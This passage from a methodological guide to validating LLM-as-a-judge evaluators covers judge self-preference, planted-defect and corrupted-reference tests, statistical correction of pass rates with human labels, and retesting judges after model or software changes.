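The judges accept 57.5% of their own errors on average and 45% of each other's, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. A lenient judge raises both figures in its row, and errors that are hard to spot raise both figures in their column, so neither can produce this difference. With only two models, the designer can't tell which one is responsible for it. Jin and colleagues' medical-image study used six models.

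The models should also make similar kinds of mistakes. Ghafouri's judges seemed to miss more errors by agents from their own model family, but the effect disappeared after adjustment for error type.

A judge from an unrelated model may be free of this bias and still be useless. In *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026), a panel of judges picked the best of three models' answers and then scored the winner against a single model's answer. Three judges that had taken no part in the selection checked the scores. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, declared a tie in 99.6% of 1,260 comparisons, so it picked a winner in only about five.

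The researchers dropped GPT-4o-mini from their main results. Under the other two independent judges, a team of three strong models had a win rate of 61%, compared with 81% under the original panel. Including GPT-4o-mini lowered the win rate to 50%, which left the team with no advantage.

Maryanskyy and colleagues also report that all 756 independent verdicts comparing a team of three identical models with a single model were ties, and conclude that the answers really were indistinguishable. But a third of those verdicts came from GPT-4o-mini, which could hardly tell answers apart. Testing it on a few pairs with a planted defect in one answer would have exposed this before the study began.

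### Withhold or corrupt the reference answer

If the judge uses a reference answer, the designer can have it grade each candidate with the correct reference, with no reference, and with a plausible wrong one. The candidates should include right answers, wrong answers that match the wrong reference, and other wrong answers.

Comparing the first two runs shows how much the reference helps, and the third shows how the judge responds to a faulty one. If the judge follows the faulty reference, the designer needs to audit the references carefully. If the judge ignores it, even a correct reference may not help where the judge needs it most.

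The designer should also submit the reference answer as a candidate. When Shi and colleagues did this with a financial memo, the judge gave it only 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had left out the charts, and the score rose to 0.98 once a vision model processed them. The judge had also given credit for the chart items while noting that it could not verify them. Deleting a necessary chart would test for this unearned credit, since the judge should then stop passing the requirements that depend on the chart.

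### Compare the verdicts with human labels

Inserted errors can only test for mistakes that someone has thought of. To measure the rest, people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts should label a random sample of the agent's real work. A convenient collection of old examples is a poor substitute because it may be easier or harder than the real work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that if designers base a correction on error rates from such a collection, the correction can be wrong.

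The correction starts from two ways for a candidate to pass. Let θ be the true share of right candidates, t the share of right candidates that the judge accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. The observed pass rate is then

p = tθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (p − f) / (t − f).

The lenient judge from the stack example passed 85% of candidates, accepting 95% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Its corrected pass rate is (0.85 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.60, which is the true share of correct candidates.

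Because the denominator is J, a small J magnifies any uncertainty. With 100 candidates, the standard error of the raw pass rate is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. Dividing by a J of 0.25 raises it to about 14 points, so the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 32% to 88%. The interval is this wide even if the designer knows t and f exactly.

In practice, the designer has to estimate t and f from human labels, which adds more uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate formula for the total variance:

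[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)².

n is the number of candidates the judge assesses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right candidates that people have labelled. The table applies the formula to the two judges from the stack example, with 200 labelled candidates, 80 wrong and 120 right.

| | Lenient judge (J = 0.25) | Stricter judge (J = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
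| Observed pass rate | 85% | 61% |
| Corrected pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Standard error with 100 candidates, t and f known exactly | 14.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Standard error with unlimited candidates, t and f from 200 human labels | 9.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error from the 200 human labels alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

With the lenient judge, the designer would learn more by ignoring its verdicts and counting how many of the 200 labelled candidates are right. The stricter judge makes the same labels more informative.

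### Getting more from few labels

Few judges may be good enough to reduce the number of human labels needed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairings of agent and judge. Using human labels to correct the judge took fewer labels than labelling the agent's answers directly in only 6 pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. These results are a best case because they assume free, unlimited verdicts and a ready supply of right and wrong answers to label.

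High accuracy did not make a judge useful for this purpose. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. Correcting Claude's verdicts would take four times as many labels as labelling GPT-5.5's answers directly.

Choi and colleagues also tested a method that needs no judge. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into a few groups. For the method to work, the groups have to differ in how often their answers are right, but the stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate.

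*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the agent's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. The method looks for the rates that best explain both the human labels and the much larger set of verdicts, while restricting the judge's error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or by up to 30% when the method also grouped candidates by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these maximum reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more labels.

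### Repeat the tests after any change

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the corrected pass rate still works if the agent's accuracy changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when the error rates differ between models, the correction can make a comparison less accurate. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 11.5 points lower on the raw verdicts and 21.8 points lower after a correction that used the same error rates for both models. The 95% interval for the corrected difference was well below zero.

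Measuring the rates separately for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, a method that relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, put Gemma 13.7 points ahead, which was the right direction but almost three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each agent, and the difference between them, before using a judge to compare agents.

Even a software update can change a judge's verdicts. Mohammadi reran the judge that saw only the agent's reply, using the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model. The share of correct runs it flagged fell from 33% to 23%. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the share it flagged fell from 34–76%, depending on the type of fault, to 20–26%.

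Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues build retesting into a system where both the agents and their judges improve over time. A new judge replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. The system then deletes the old judge's scores and reassesses the agents' work. When the researchers kept the old scores, a new judge barely changed the ranking of the agents.

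An agent in training can learn new errors after the judge has passed its tests, so people need to label fresh samples of the agent's work throughout the run.
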